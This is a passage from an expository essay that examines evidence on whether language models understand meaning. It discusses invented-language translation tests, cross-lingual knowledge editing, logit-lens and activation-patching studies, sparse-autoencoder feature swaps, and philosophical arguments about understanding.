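| Setting | Median similarity, first version | Median similarity, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Qwen with thinking | 0.91 | 0.17 |
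| Qwen without thinking | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.34 |

With the first version, the models mostly added near-synonyms or forms of the same verb, which is the easiest way to produce two verbs in a row. With the stricter version, they wrote sentences more like "Birds chirped twerkqw in the trees". Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the models must have acted on a relation between meanings, because the instruction names no particular verb and only requires one far in meaning from the verb already in the sentence.

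This is good evidence against explaining the result by neighbouring words alone. Still, the word "random" often appears with silly examples on the internet, so it may have made verbs such as "twerk" and "snort" more likely without any comparison of meanings. A test could rule this out by requesting extra verbs at a specified distance in meaning from the main verb, such as related verbs that are not synonyms.

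The measure also counts some answers that break the rule as correct. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly". The two verbs are unrelated, as they should be, but GPT-4o put the ending on "loved", the verb the sentence needs, instead of on "sleep". The researchers haven't yet checked how often this happened. The stricter rule also seems to have reduced the number of pairs GPT-4o formed correctly, which fell from 1,085 to 594 across its 50 stories.

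### Tense markers that change places

In the first translation task, which has a right answer, the model learns about two invented languages, A and B, and has to translate two short sentences from A into B. Both languages mark tense with the same three endings but assign them different meanings.

| Ending | Meaning in A | Meaning in B |
|---|---|---|
| -qw | past | future |
| -jx | present | past |
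| -kz | future | present |

The second sentence to translate is *Marypq-gvijw qtoqw*, which means "Mary's mother smiled". In language A, *pq* marks possession, *gvijw* means "mother", *qto* is the root of "smile", and *-qw* marks the past tense.

Language B has no word for "mother". It describes a relative with a pronoun, the word "before" repeated once for each generation back, and the name of the person they are related to. The prompt gives the example of John's grandfather, who is *vfmqimqiJohn*, "he-before-before-John". Mary's mother is a woman one generation earlier, so the answer is *pxmqiMary*, from *px* ("she"), *mqi* ("before") and *Mary*.

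The verb keeps its root but takes language B's past ending, so *qtoqw* becomes *qtojx* and the translation is *PxmqiMary qtojx*. If the verb stayed *qtoqw*, the sentence would mean that Mary's mother will smile.

If hyphens are ignored, only one of the 50 answers listed for Qwen with thinking matches the full two-sentence key. But more than a dozen others differ from it only by omitting the final *k* of the other verb, *gjyqazk* ("speak"). Those answers have the right tense endings and describe the mother correctly.

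More than half of GPT-4o's answers contain *vfmqimqiMary*, which means Mary's grandfather. The model evidently copied the pattern for John's grandfather from the prompt and changed the name, a textbook case of surface pattern reuse. Yet in several of these two-word answers, the verb is *qtojx*, which has the correct new tense ending.

The tense result has a weakness. In every run, the model translated the same two sentences, both in the past tense, and the description of language B lists the past ending first. A model that always used the first ending on the list would have got every verb right. The prompt also includes an English gloss that labels the verbs as past, so the model didn't have to work out the tense from language A. Adding present and future sentences and changing the order of the list would show whether a model matches endings to meanings.

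### An answer with no characters from the prompt

A model could get much of a translation like this right by copying, since *Mary*, *qto* and *mqi* all appear in the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore designed a harder task in which the prompt spells out every number and symbol as a word, while the answer consists of digits and punctuation, so no character of the correct answer appears in the prompt.

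The sentences are "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The correct answer for the first one is `354075608095!-`, which breaks down like this:

- `354` is "her": 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female and 4 makes it possessive.
- `756` is "mother's": 7 is a male parent, 5 makes it female and 6 marks possession on words other than pronouns.
- `8` is "cat".
- `95!` is "was happy": 9 is "to be", 5 marks the past and the exclamation mark shows a positive feeling.
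- `0` stands for the space between words, and the dash ends the sentence.

The digit 5 means "female" in one place and "past" in another, so the solver can't use a simple substitution table. The solver has to combine about 17 rules.

The researchers scored each answer by comparing its short runs of characters with those in the key. The score is 1 if the two have the same runs in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. The table gives medians for both translation tasks.

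| Setting | Tense-marker task | Digit task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with thinking | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen without thinking | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| OLMo | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.39 | 0 |

A few of the answers from Qwen with thinking match the full 26-character digit key exactly. A program that picked each character at random from the ten digits and three punctuation marks would produce the key about once in 10^29 attempts. Copying, the most obvious alternative to random guessing, can't produce it either.

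The two Qwen settings use the same trained model, so both could draw on the same learning. Writing out intermediate steps raised the median from 0.05 to 0.65. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be controlling which learned patterns guide the answer, more than a lack of knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the model can apply 17 rules one at a time but not all at once. In either case, a poor score without written reasoning is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

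### How far to trust the similarity scores

The scores in the tense-marker task overstate the models' performance. The researchers compared the models with random strings, which scored 0, so every model appeared to do better than chance. But a model that ignored the task and copied the original sentences would also beat random strings, because those sentences share *Mary* and the verb roots with the answer key. Llama did this several times, and GPT-4o did it at least twice. Llama's score of 0.39 is therefore little evidence that it followed the rules. The score of the untranslated sentences would be a fairer baseline.

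Scoring in the digit task is sometimes too harsh. Qwen, run without thinking, once wrote `348679#` for the second sentence. This answer contains "his", "cat's", "father" and a sad form of "to be", all in the right order, but it lacks the zeros between words and the past marker. Such an answer shares few runs of characters with the answer key, so it scores close to 0 even though the model applied many of the rules.

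The key is also open to dispute. According to the prompt, the exclamation mark attaches "to the verb stem directly". The stem is 9, so a literal reader would write `9!5` for "was happy", but the key has `95!`. More than a dozen of Qwen's answers with thinking put the mark right after the stem, and in a few of them the only other mistake is a stray space. The researchers acknowledge that their keys may not be the only correct answers.

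These problems affect the models' ranking and the size of the differences. The exact matches are the strongest evidence in the study because they don't depend on the scores.

### Does this refute the parrot?

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* argues only against the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, a narrower claim than its title suggests. Its conclusion is an existence proof, so it only has to show that some model sometimes gives an answer that surface regularities can't plausibly explain. The exact answers to the digit task seem to meet this standard.

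All of the models date from before mid-2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Their age doesn't weaken an existence proof, because a single old model can be a counterexample to a claim about all language models. It does limit what can be concluded from the failures, since OLMo's score of zero on the digit task doesn't show that a model from late 2026 would also fail.

The failures don't undermine the proof either. Zimmerman and colleagues reply that they chose difficult rules on purpose, and that a system can represent a rule and still have trouble producing the right form. This is the distinction between competence and performance. They don't claim that the models reason or that their understanding is like a person's.

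Another objection is that developers train models to follow instructions, so following one more is nothing new. The researchers answer that a general habit of following instructions isn't enough to follow a particular one. They can follow instructions themselves, but they couldn't follow one in an alien language without some way of representing what they were supposed to do. This answer is persuasive. The results also count against the idea of separate skills, since no model could have learned these languages from text. But they don't rule out a pivot through English, especially as Qwen did its written reasoning in English.

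The researchers also extend their conclusion to models trained only to predict text, but their evidence for this is thin. Llama is the only such model in the study. Its stories in the new language were not reliably different from its English stories written with the list in view, and it showed no detectable success on the digit task. Its best result is the drop in verb similarity from 0.87 to 0.34, which is based on 68 verb pairs from 50 stories in one version and 131 in the other. This is some evidence, but the experiment would be worth repeating with a stronger model of the same kind.

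Zimmerman and colleagues also point out that performance generally fell as the rules became more complex. They think this is what one would expect if the models were working from meaning, and they see no reason for it if surface patterns were responsible. But one plausible reason is that the more complex languages also tend to look less like English. Across the study's seven prompts, the best single predictor of a low score was that the answer contained no ordinary English. The models scored lower on the story made of rare letter pairs, which has essentially one rule, than on the extra verbs, which have two or three. The prompts have different scoring methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an unfamiliar form in itself makes a task harder.

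The researchers accept this and say that models are not parrots "but they can act like them". They also point out that the same models score highly on standard tests, with GPT-4 getting 92 per cent on a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that models can pass some of these tests without the ability the tests are supposed to measure.

Their paper is the first of two parts and covers seven of 17 sets of prompts. The second is to include a language whose sentences alternate between two unusual word orders ("The forest the hiker entered. Stumbled the hiker over roots.") and a translation task with a worked example. It should also include a closer study of the mistakes, some of which are hard to interpret from the output alone. For example, Qwen with thinking sometimes wrote "-sqw" where the rule required "-qw". The researchers speculate that the model had the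 rule right but added an "s" when writing the ending because "sq" is common in English spelling. If so, the rule and the slip arose at different stages inside the model, and researchers would have to examine its internal processing to find them.

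## What is shared inside the model

Two models could give identical answers in English and Swahili even if one stores each fact once and the other stores a separate copy for each language. A researcher could tell them apart by changing a stored fact, but not by asking questions. If changing the fact in English also changes the Swahili answer, both languages use the same copy. If the Swahili answer stays the same, the model probably has a second copy.

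Anyone with a copy of a model can make such changes, because everything inside it is numbers. Training sets the *weights*, which stay fixed while the model is in use. When the model reads a text, it also builds a temporary *state* for each token, a list of a few thousand numbers. The state passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer reads the numbers and adds to their values. At the bottom of the stack, the state records little more than which token it belongs to. The layers in between compute whatever the model works out about a question, and at the top the model converts the state into probabilities for the next token.

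### Editing a fact in one language

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested for second copies by editing the weights. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Find a fact that the model knows in one language, such as Alan Turing's birthplace.
2. Choose a false but plausible answer, such as another city.
3. Adjust the weights until the model gives the false answer in that language.
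4. Check that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly.
5. Ask about the edited fact in the other languages and count how often the false answer appears.

The study used three editing methods. Two target the middle layers that earlier research had linked to recalling facts, and the third trains the model further on the false statement. The methods' results correlated strongly, at 0.87. The edits did some damage, but on average the models still got more than 70 per cent of unrelated facts right.

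The researchers edited 500 known facts per language, in 13 languages, in models with 7 billion parameters. When BLOOM, the model built to cover the most languages, got a fact right in one language, it also got it right in a language with a different script 36 per cent of the time on average. But an edit carried over to such a language only 8.4 per cent of the time. If BLOOM had stored each fact it got right in both languages only once, the two figures should have been much closer.

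Edits spread most easily between languages with the same script, such as English and Italian or Russian and Bulgarian. Agreement between the models' answers in different languages poorly predicted how well edits would spread. Answers agreed more between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among Cyrillic-script languages, but edits spread better among the Cyrillic-script ones.

Differences in script make the results harder to interpret. "Turing" has the same spelling in English and Italian, so an edit tied to that spelling would carry over even if the model stored nothing more abstract. Between English and Hebrew, an edit could fail to carry over even if the model stored something more abstract, because the model processes the Hebrew spelling by a route that the edit didn't change. The figure of 8.4 per cent may therefore understate how much the languages share, and the higher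 figures between languages that share a script may overstate it.

Even so, these models clearly stored a good deal of knowledge that they could retrieve in only some languages. On average they knew 42.5 per cent of the facts in at least one language but only 27.6 per cent in their best language. All of them are small by current standards, and newer models' answers are much more consistent across languages. Finding out whether newer models also store more facts only once would take the same kind of editing.

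### Reading the middle layers as words

The simplest way to look at a state is the *logit lens*, which a writer called nostalgebraist described on LessWrong in 2020. Normally the model converts only the final state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, so the researcher can see which tokens are most likely at that point.

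Lim and colleagues applied it to the multiple-choice questions on which they had measured consistency. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answer options in the question's own language with that of the same options in English. In the smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the middle layers gave the English options higher probability. In the largest Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, the options in the question's own language had higher probability from layer 22 on, and the larger Qwen models showed a similar trend. The researchers conclude that small models mostly work in a shared space close to English, while large ones move into separate regions for different languages. This could explain why the larger models were more accurate than the smaller ones but not much more consistent.

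Languages whose states were further from English tended to have lower accuracy, especially in the smaller models. Unfamiliarity could cause both, since a model that has seen little Yoruba will probably represent it oddly and answer badly in it. So the researchers tried moving the states. Using 50 questions, they calculated the average shift from the model's states for the other language to its states for English, then added this shift to its states for new questions. With the smallest Gemma, this made the answers more accurate and closer to the English ones, while subtracting the shift made them worse. The model's familiarity with the language was the same in each run, so the position of the state must itself affect the answers. The larger models gained much less.

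This doesn't settle whether large models process each language separately. A state could contain one part that represents the idea and is shared across languages, and another that marks the language as Spanish. The logit lens would decode the combination as a Spanish word. The lens can also only express a state in words from the model's vocabulary, so if no word matches, it will return the nearest ones or nonsense.

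### Moving a concept between languages

Activation patching avoids the need to read a state at all. The researcher copies it into another run and observes what the model does with it. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, explain their version with this example:

1. The model translates the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. The researchers save its state at the last token of the word each time.
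2. They average the saved states.
3. The model then starts to translate *seelik*, "skirt", from Estonian into French. At the matching position, the researchers overwrite its state with the average, from a chosen layer upwards.
4. They check which French word the model writes.

If the model writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the averaged state must have carried the concept without determining the output language. A state that was meaningful only in Polish or Spanish would be unlikely to make the model produce the right French word.

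The main tests were stricter than the example because the averages left out English and both languages of the interrupted translation. They used 256 pairs of nouns and 26 versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the new word at least about as accurately as when it translated that word normally. This was already true early in training, which counts against the idea that a model first learns each language separately and only later merges them. How well a language fitted into the shared space depended on how much of it was in the training data. The model mostly failed to translate words at all when either language was Swahili or Welsh, which its training data didn't include.

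Surprisingly, patching sometimes beat ordinary translation. Körner and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found that the model often hadn't become better at translating. The French word *coin* means "corner", but the model tended to copy it into English as "coin". *Femme* can mean "woman" or "wife", and the answer key accepted only one of them. Averaging over several other languages removes the misleading spelling and can favour one sense. Some of the apparent gains came from these effects, which still suggest that the average held something closer to a meaning than to a spelling.

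*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used patching to find out when a model determines different aspects of a translation. In one example, Llama 3 is translating "I saw the green car" into French, and the next word should be *voiture* ("car") because French puts this adjective after the noun. In another run, the model is translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. The researchers copied the state from a single layer of the Dutch run into the French run, and the result depended on which layer they copied.

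| Layer copied | Next word | What now matches the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and meaning |

At layer 14, the model still describes a green car in French, but it puts the adjective before the noun, as Dutch does. The model evidently determines word order before it determines the language of the word. The same sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of three models and three grammatical constructions. In the ninth, word order and language changed together. The effect on word order alone was modest, and negligible in the smallest model, so the division into stages is only a tendency.

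These two studies are strong evidence against the idea that the model has wholly separate skills for each language, at least for translating common words. A researcher can change the language of the output without changing its content, or change the content without changing the language, which would be difficult if the model had one self-contained system for French and another for Dutch. However, both studies used simple material, such as the noun "mill", so the finding may not extend to more complex content, such as the order of three events.

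### Is the common space English?

Researchers disagree about what languages share inside the model. According to *Separating Syntax from Language*, Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that the middle layers often read as English during translation before shifting to the target language. Schut and colleagues found in 2025 that injecting English representations can improve a model's performance. These results suggest that the model uses English as a pivot. Also in 2025, Harrasse and colleagues reported that models develop shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in their training, and Dumas and colleagues used patching to argue that a concept's representation is separate from any language. These findings suggest that languages share a representation space that isn't specific to any of them.

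Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) provides the strongest single example on the English side. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes information the way the last one does, which is often false for early layers. The Jacobian lens instead measures, over a thousand texts, how a small change in a layer's state affects the tokens the model produces at that point or later. Averaging these effects gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, a pattern of numbers that, when added to the layer's state, generally makes the model more likely to produce that token.

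The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). It answered 大 ("big"), and its middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The English words therefore helped determine the Chinese answer.

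But the direction for "big" might stand for bigness in general rather than for the English word. Researchers could test this by looking for something that English doesn't express, such as the Swahili distinction between singular and plural "you". If the middle layers held an English version of a Swahili question, this distinction should disappear there unless the translation spelled it out, but it should survive if they held a state that belongs to no language. None of these experiments tested whether such a distinction survives.

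Word order provides some evidence that Llama 3 doesn't translate by first writing the whole sentence in English. When it translates the German *den roten Apfel* ("the red apple") into French, its middle layers contain English words when it is about to produce the next word. An English translation would continue with "red", but the layers favour "apple", since the noun comes first in French. The model seems to combine English vocabulary with French word order.

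The mix of languages in the training text also seems to matter. *Separating Syntax from Language* found English words in the middle layers of Llama 3, whose training text was mostly English, and of Aya Expanse, whose mix is unknown. It found none in mGPT, whose training text was balanced across languages. mGPT is also the smallest of the three, but its size probably doesn't explain the result, because Lim and colleagues found that small models stay closer to English than large ones.

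The evidence best fits a space shared across languages but biased towards whichever language dominated training. The difference between pivoting through that language and using a shared task representation is therefore partly a matter of degree. The argument from varied performance depends more on whether the shared state loses information that English leaves out, because a model that lost it would have represented the English version of the task rather than the task itself.

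A shared space can also exist in a model that gives inconsistent answers across languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that models hold factual knowledge in a common space through most of their layers and switch to the output language only in the last few. Wrong answers often arose during that switch, even when the model answered correctly in other languages. Bypassing the final layers with a simple shortcut improved both accuracy and consistency. These results are internal evidence for the defence that a model can have a competence and still fail to show it.

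This finding and the editing results, in which facts rarely carried over between scripts, could both be true of the same model, though they may seem to conflict. A model could store a fact separately for English and Hebrew, then represent it in the same way after recalling it from either store. The two studies used different models and methods.

### Programming languages

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues asked similar questions about code in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025). They used the logit lens to read the intermediate layers of two Llama-family models as the models translated code between 21 pairs of programming languages. English tokens had high probabilities in the second half of those layers.

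This finding is even harder to interpret for code than for French or Chinese, because programming languages take many of their keywords from English, including "if", "while" and "return". A middle layer that reads as "return" could represent the English word, the Python keyword, or the general idea of handing back a result.

The researchers also compared 11 programming languages and English, looking for *neurons* (single units within a layer) that responded to one programming language more than to others. The neurons that favoured particular languages were mostly in the lowest layers, while those exclusive to one language tended to be near the top. This pattern is consistent with a model that uses partly separate components to process input in different languages, shares much of the processing in between, and separates the languages again to produce output. Some languages overlapped so much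 with others that the researchers couldn't isolate neurons for them.

That overlap may only reflect similar notation. Loops look almost the same in many programming languages, so a neuron that responds to the wording would respond in all of them. Activity alone also doesn't show what a neuron contributes to the answer. A more demanding test would copy the model's state for a loop in a Java program into a run on a program in a language with very different notation, and check whether the model then predicted the loop's output correctly.

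### When similar states are not interchangeable

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) gives good reason not to conclude that a model solves the English and Russian versions of a problem in the same way just because its states for the two look alike. Bogdanov and Huang compared five small models on school mathematics in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, using only problems that a model had solved correctly in all six.

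The study used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network that learns to describe each of the model's states as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. A single number in a state usually contributes to many different things, so looking at the numbers one by one is not very informative. The set contained between 8,192 and 12,288 features, and at most 128 could be active at a time. Learning to rebuild the original state from so few features forces the network to find recurring patterns, some of which make sense to people. One kind of feature responded to the verb that introduces the answer, whatever the language.

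The researchers trained two autoencoders for each layer they studied. One was trained only to rebuild states, while the other was also trained to give similar features to states from the same problem in different languages. The language model stayed the same.

Then they swapped features:

1. Take the model's states for the same problem in two languages, say English and Russian.
2. Find the features that are active in both.
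3. In the English state, replace the values of those features with the Russian values, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Put the altered state back and let the model continue.
5. Measure how much its probabilities for the next token have changed.

If the features do the same job in both languages, the swap should change the model's predictions little. Bogdanov and Huang measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is a token's probability before the swap and *q* its probability after. It is 0 when nothing changes. If only two tokens were possible and the probability of the more likely one fell from 90 to 85 per cent, the divergence would be about 0.01. A fall to 50 per cent would give about 0.37. Bogdanov and Huang subtracted the change produced by same-language swaps and divided by the number of features swapped.

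They separately measured similarity with *centered kernel alignment*, which compares how two sets of states arrange the same problems. Two maps of the same towns would score high even if one were upside down, because the same towns are close together on both.

The table shows the effect of replacing the ordinary autoencoder with the one trained for similarity. The second column gives the share of active features that two languages had in common under the ordinary autoencoder, across the layers tested.

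| Model | Features in common | Average gain in similarity | Layers where swaps did less damage per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

Similarity rose in all five models, but the features became more interchangeable at every layer only in the two Qwen models. Llama had by far the largest gain in similarity, but swapping features did more damage than before at most of its layers. In Gemma, swapping did more damage at every layer.

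The language model never changed, so the extra similarity came from how the autoencoder described the model's states. A researcher who saw only the similarity scores could have concluded that Llama had a common way of solving problems, when the autoencoder had largely created that appearance. The same error is possible in any study that infers shared processing from similar states, including studies that rely on clusters in a plot.

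Sharing active features also does not guarantee that the model uses them in the same way in both languages. At one layer of Gemma, the two languages shared 94 per cent of their active features under the ordinary autoencoder, yet swapping the features' values between languages changed the model's most likely next token 61.5 per cent of the time. Some disruption was to be expected because the swap replaced nearly everything the autoencoder had described, but it should have been much smaller if the values had served the same function in both languages.

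In most of the comparisons, swapping in features from the same problem in another language did less damage than swapping in features from a different problem or scrambled values. The shared features therefore usually carried something about the particular problem. But they may not have carried the arithmetic. The features that the languages shared most consistently marked the ends of reasoning steps or the move from reasoning to answer. The study also measured only the next token at the end of the reasoning, not whether a swap changed the final number. A feature that means "the answer comes next" could be interchangeable between English and Russian and have no effect on whether the answer is right.

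### One representation, several questions

Most of these experiments keep the task the same and change the language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mostly does the reverse, testing whether one representation can serve different questions, which is closer to generality across tasks than across forms.

The researchers gave Claude unfinished sentences about France's capital, its language and its continent. Each time, they made the same change, swapping the Jacobian lens direction for "France" with the one for "China". Claude then completed each sentence as if it were about China. So the separate processes that look up a capital and a language must have been using the same representation of the country.

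The swap made the appropriate new answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The failures with number words could mean that the model calculates without using these representations, or that it uses them in a form the lens can't identify.

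Intermediate steps behaved in the same way. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude has to identify the animal as a spider without saying so. Replacing the "spider" direction inside the model with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, a similar swap worked 70 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that the spider direction didn't simply encode the number 8.

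The researchers call this collection of nameable concepts a workspace, after a theory about the human brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. About 25 of the directions are active at any time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's states. To find out what depends on them, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning rather than its ability to produce those words.

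The model still wrote fluently, but it lost some abilities and kept others:

- **Largely unaffected:** multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a passage, judging whether a review is positive, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and picking the odd one out.
- **Badly affected:** questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a shift cipher, writing sonnets, and trivia questions without answer options.

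With the strongest version of the block, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of questions that required an intermediate step. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written text could hold the steps that the workspace no longer could.

Multiple-choice exams are also a common way to compare a model's performance across languages. If a model can pass such an exam with its workspace blocked, then passing it in fifteen languages is weak evidence that the model has a flexible representation of the questions' meaning. Translation and questions with an unstated intermediate step seem to be better tests. This inference goes beyond the experiments, which didn't block the workspace on the same exam in several languages.

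The paper's main experiments include little about different languages. Besides the Chinese antonym, the researchers used eight passages in various languages and swapped the direction for the language's name. With a Spanish passage, they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence.

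The word "Spanish" was about equally visible in the lens in all of these tasks, but changing it affected only some of them. The model evidently has another way of keeping track of Spanish, which it uses to write the language. The same may be true of tense. When Claude continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense without "past" appearing in the lens, but the word did appear when the researchers asked when the story took place. A model could therefore follow a grammar rule when writing without having the rule available for other uses. This might help explain why the models that misjudged Lena's run down the stairs could still explain what aspect is, although testing this would take a similar experiment on those models.

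### What a shared representation has to do

A representation supports the claim that a model solves a task in the same way across forms only if it is present when the model is given the task in each form, the model uses it, and changing it changes the answer accordingly in every form. Similar states or a word in the logit lens can establish only that something is present, and the Spanish passages show why that isn't enough.

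A researcher could use the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Carla to test all three conditions. The researcher would first give the model a Swahili version with the order reversed, so that Carla calls first and Ann leaves last. The researcher would then copy the state that seems to hold this order into an English run of the original puzzle, in which Ann leaves first. If the state represents the order of events, and the English run uses it, the model should answer as if Carla had called before Ann left.

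The choice of question matters because the copied state might contain an answer instead of the order of events. In the Swahili version, the answer to "Had Ann left when Carla called?" is no. If the English run uses the same question, a change from yes to no could mean that the model received the new order or just the word "no". The researcher should therefore ask a different question in English, "Had Carla called when Ann left?" The correct answer is no without the copied state and yes with the reversed order. A change from no to yes can't come from copying the Swahili answer, which was no.

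The next step would be to copy the same state into the Python version and the version without tense. The program's output should change from `True` to `False`, and the content of the other reply should change while the reply stays tenseless. As controls, the researcher could copy states from unrelated puzzles, which shouldn't have these effects, and remove the state, which should make the model worse at every version of the puzzle.

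Körner and colleagues came close to this for single nouns in translation, and the Anthropic researchers did for facts about countries across several questions. None of these experiments did it for a whole problem posed in natural language, in code and under a writing constraint. Such an experiment might well give mixed results. If the copied state worked in English, Swahili and Python but not in the tenseless version, the first three forms would share a representation, and the model would be handling the tenseless version in some other way.

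## From a shared representation to understanding

Suppose the copying experiment on the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Carla worked perfectly, showing that one state inside the model represents the order of the three events and that the model uses it to answer in English, Swahili, Python and tenseless prose. Reusing surface patterns could not explain that result. Whether the model would also understand the puzzle depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers and computer scientists have given at least four answers.

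### Contact with something beyond text

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only on text would lack understanding. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Intents concern something outside language, such as getting a window opened. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Because a model trained only on text has been given expressions without intents, they argue that no amount of text could teach it the intents.

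They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, so it can't help.

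Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, which continued it with "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would offer sensible advice. This weakens their prediction that a demanding enough conversation would expose a system that had learned only from text, but it isn't a clean test because current chatbots have also learned from human ratings and often from pictures. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that links words to other things. They make a similar concession about code. A model that had seen only Java programs would have no way to learn what running them does, but published code often includes unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output. They accept that a learner able to recognise these tests would have some evidence of what programs do.

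One reply to Bender and Koller's octopus argument is that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to each other. Ohmer and colleagues attribute this view to Piantadosi and Hill, and cite evidence that models' internal representations of colour words and spatial terms are arranged much like the actual colours and spatial relations. Another reply, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* takes from Mollo and Millière, is that training selects internal states for what they do, so a state can have the function of representing something and can misrepresent it. For example, researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. On this account, the claim is an error by the model's own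 standards because the feature's function is to track the bridge. Bender and Koller could answer that only the pictures connect the feature to a bridge, because the text connects it only to other text.

The puzzle about Ann hardly tests any of this. "Ann wugged before Ben blicked, and Ben blicked before Carla daxed" supports the same conclusion about Ann and Carla, so the octopus could solve the puzzle without knowing what leaving or calling is. The only relation that matters is "before", and a text learner arguably has direct contact with it, since its input arrives in an order. A better test of contact would be to show the model silent footage from a camera in Ann's hallway and ask whether it fits the sentence.

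Success across languages can't settle the matter either. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without matched sentences. They admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that one could keep the conclusion by accepting that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. Someone who accepts this won't count a shared representation as evidence of understanding, because a system could then learn to convert one form into another without learning meaning.

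### One meaning, many descriptions

Frege wanted to explain why "the morning star is the evening star" is informative when "the morning star is the morning star" isn't, although both names refer to Venus. He proposed that an expression has both a *reference*, the thing itself, and a *sense*, the way it presents that thing. Ohmer and colleagues combine this with Wittgenstein's idea that language gets its meaning from its effect on the world. On this view, the world anchors many different expressions, and a speaker who knows that two of them are equivalent should treat them alike. They ask what anyone who had grasped a meaning would be able to do, however they had acquired it.

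On this view, a shared representation comes closest to being sufficient for understanding. People seem to have one too, since the studies Ohmer and colleagues cite suggest that bilinguals represent words separately in each language but share a representation of their meanings. A shared representation would also remove the worry that a model that answers consistently across forms had merely mastered each form separately.

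Under Frege's theory, inconsistent answers also don't necessarily show a lack of understanding. A person can understand both names for Venus without knowing that they refer to the same planet, and any conflicting answers would then come from ignorance of astronomy, not of language. This is why it matters that the model translated the questions itself in the multisense experiments.

The theory suggests a harder test than translation. A tester could write "Ben's sister left before Ben arrived, and Ben arrived before Carla called" and ask whether Ann had left by the time Carla called. The sentence doesn't give enough information to answer. If the tester adds that Ann is Ben's only sister, the answer becomes yes. A model might represent the order of events with the same internal state in every language and still fail to apply that order to Ann once she is identified as Ben's sister.

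### Recombining the parts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. If someone can think that Ann left and that Ben arrived, they must also be able to think that Ann arrived and that Ben left. Otherwise they don't have an idea of Ann that is separate from the idea of leaving. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a number leaving.

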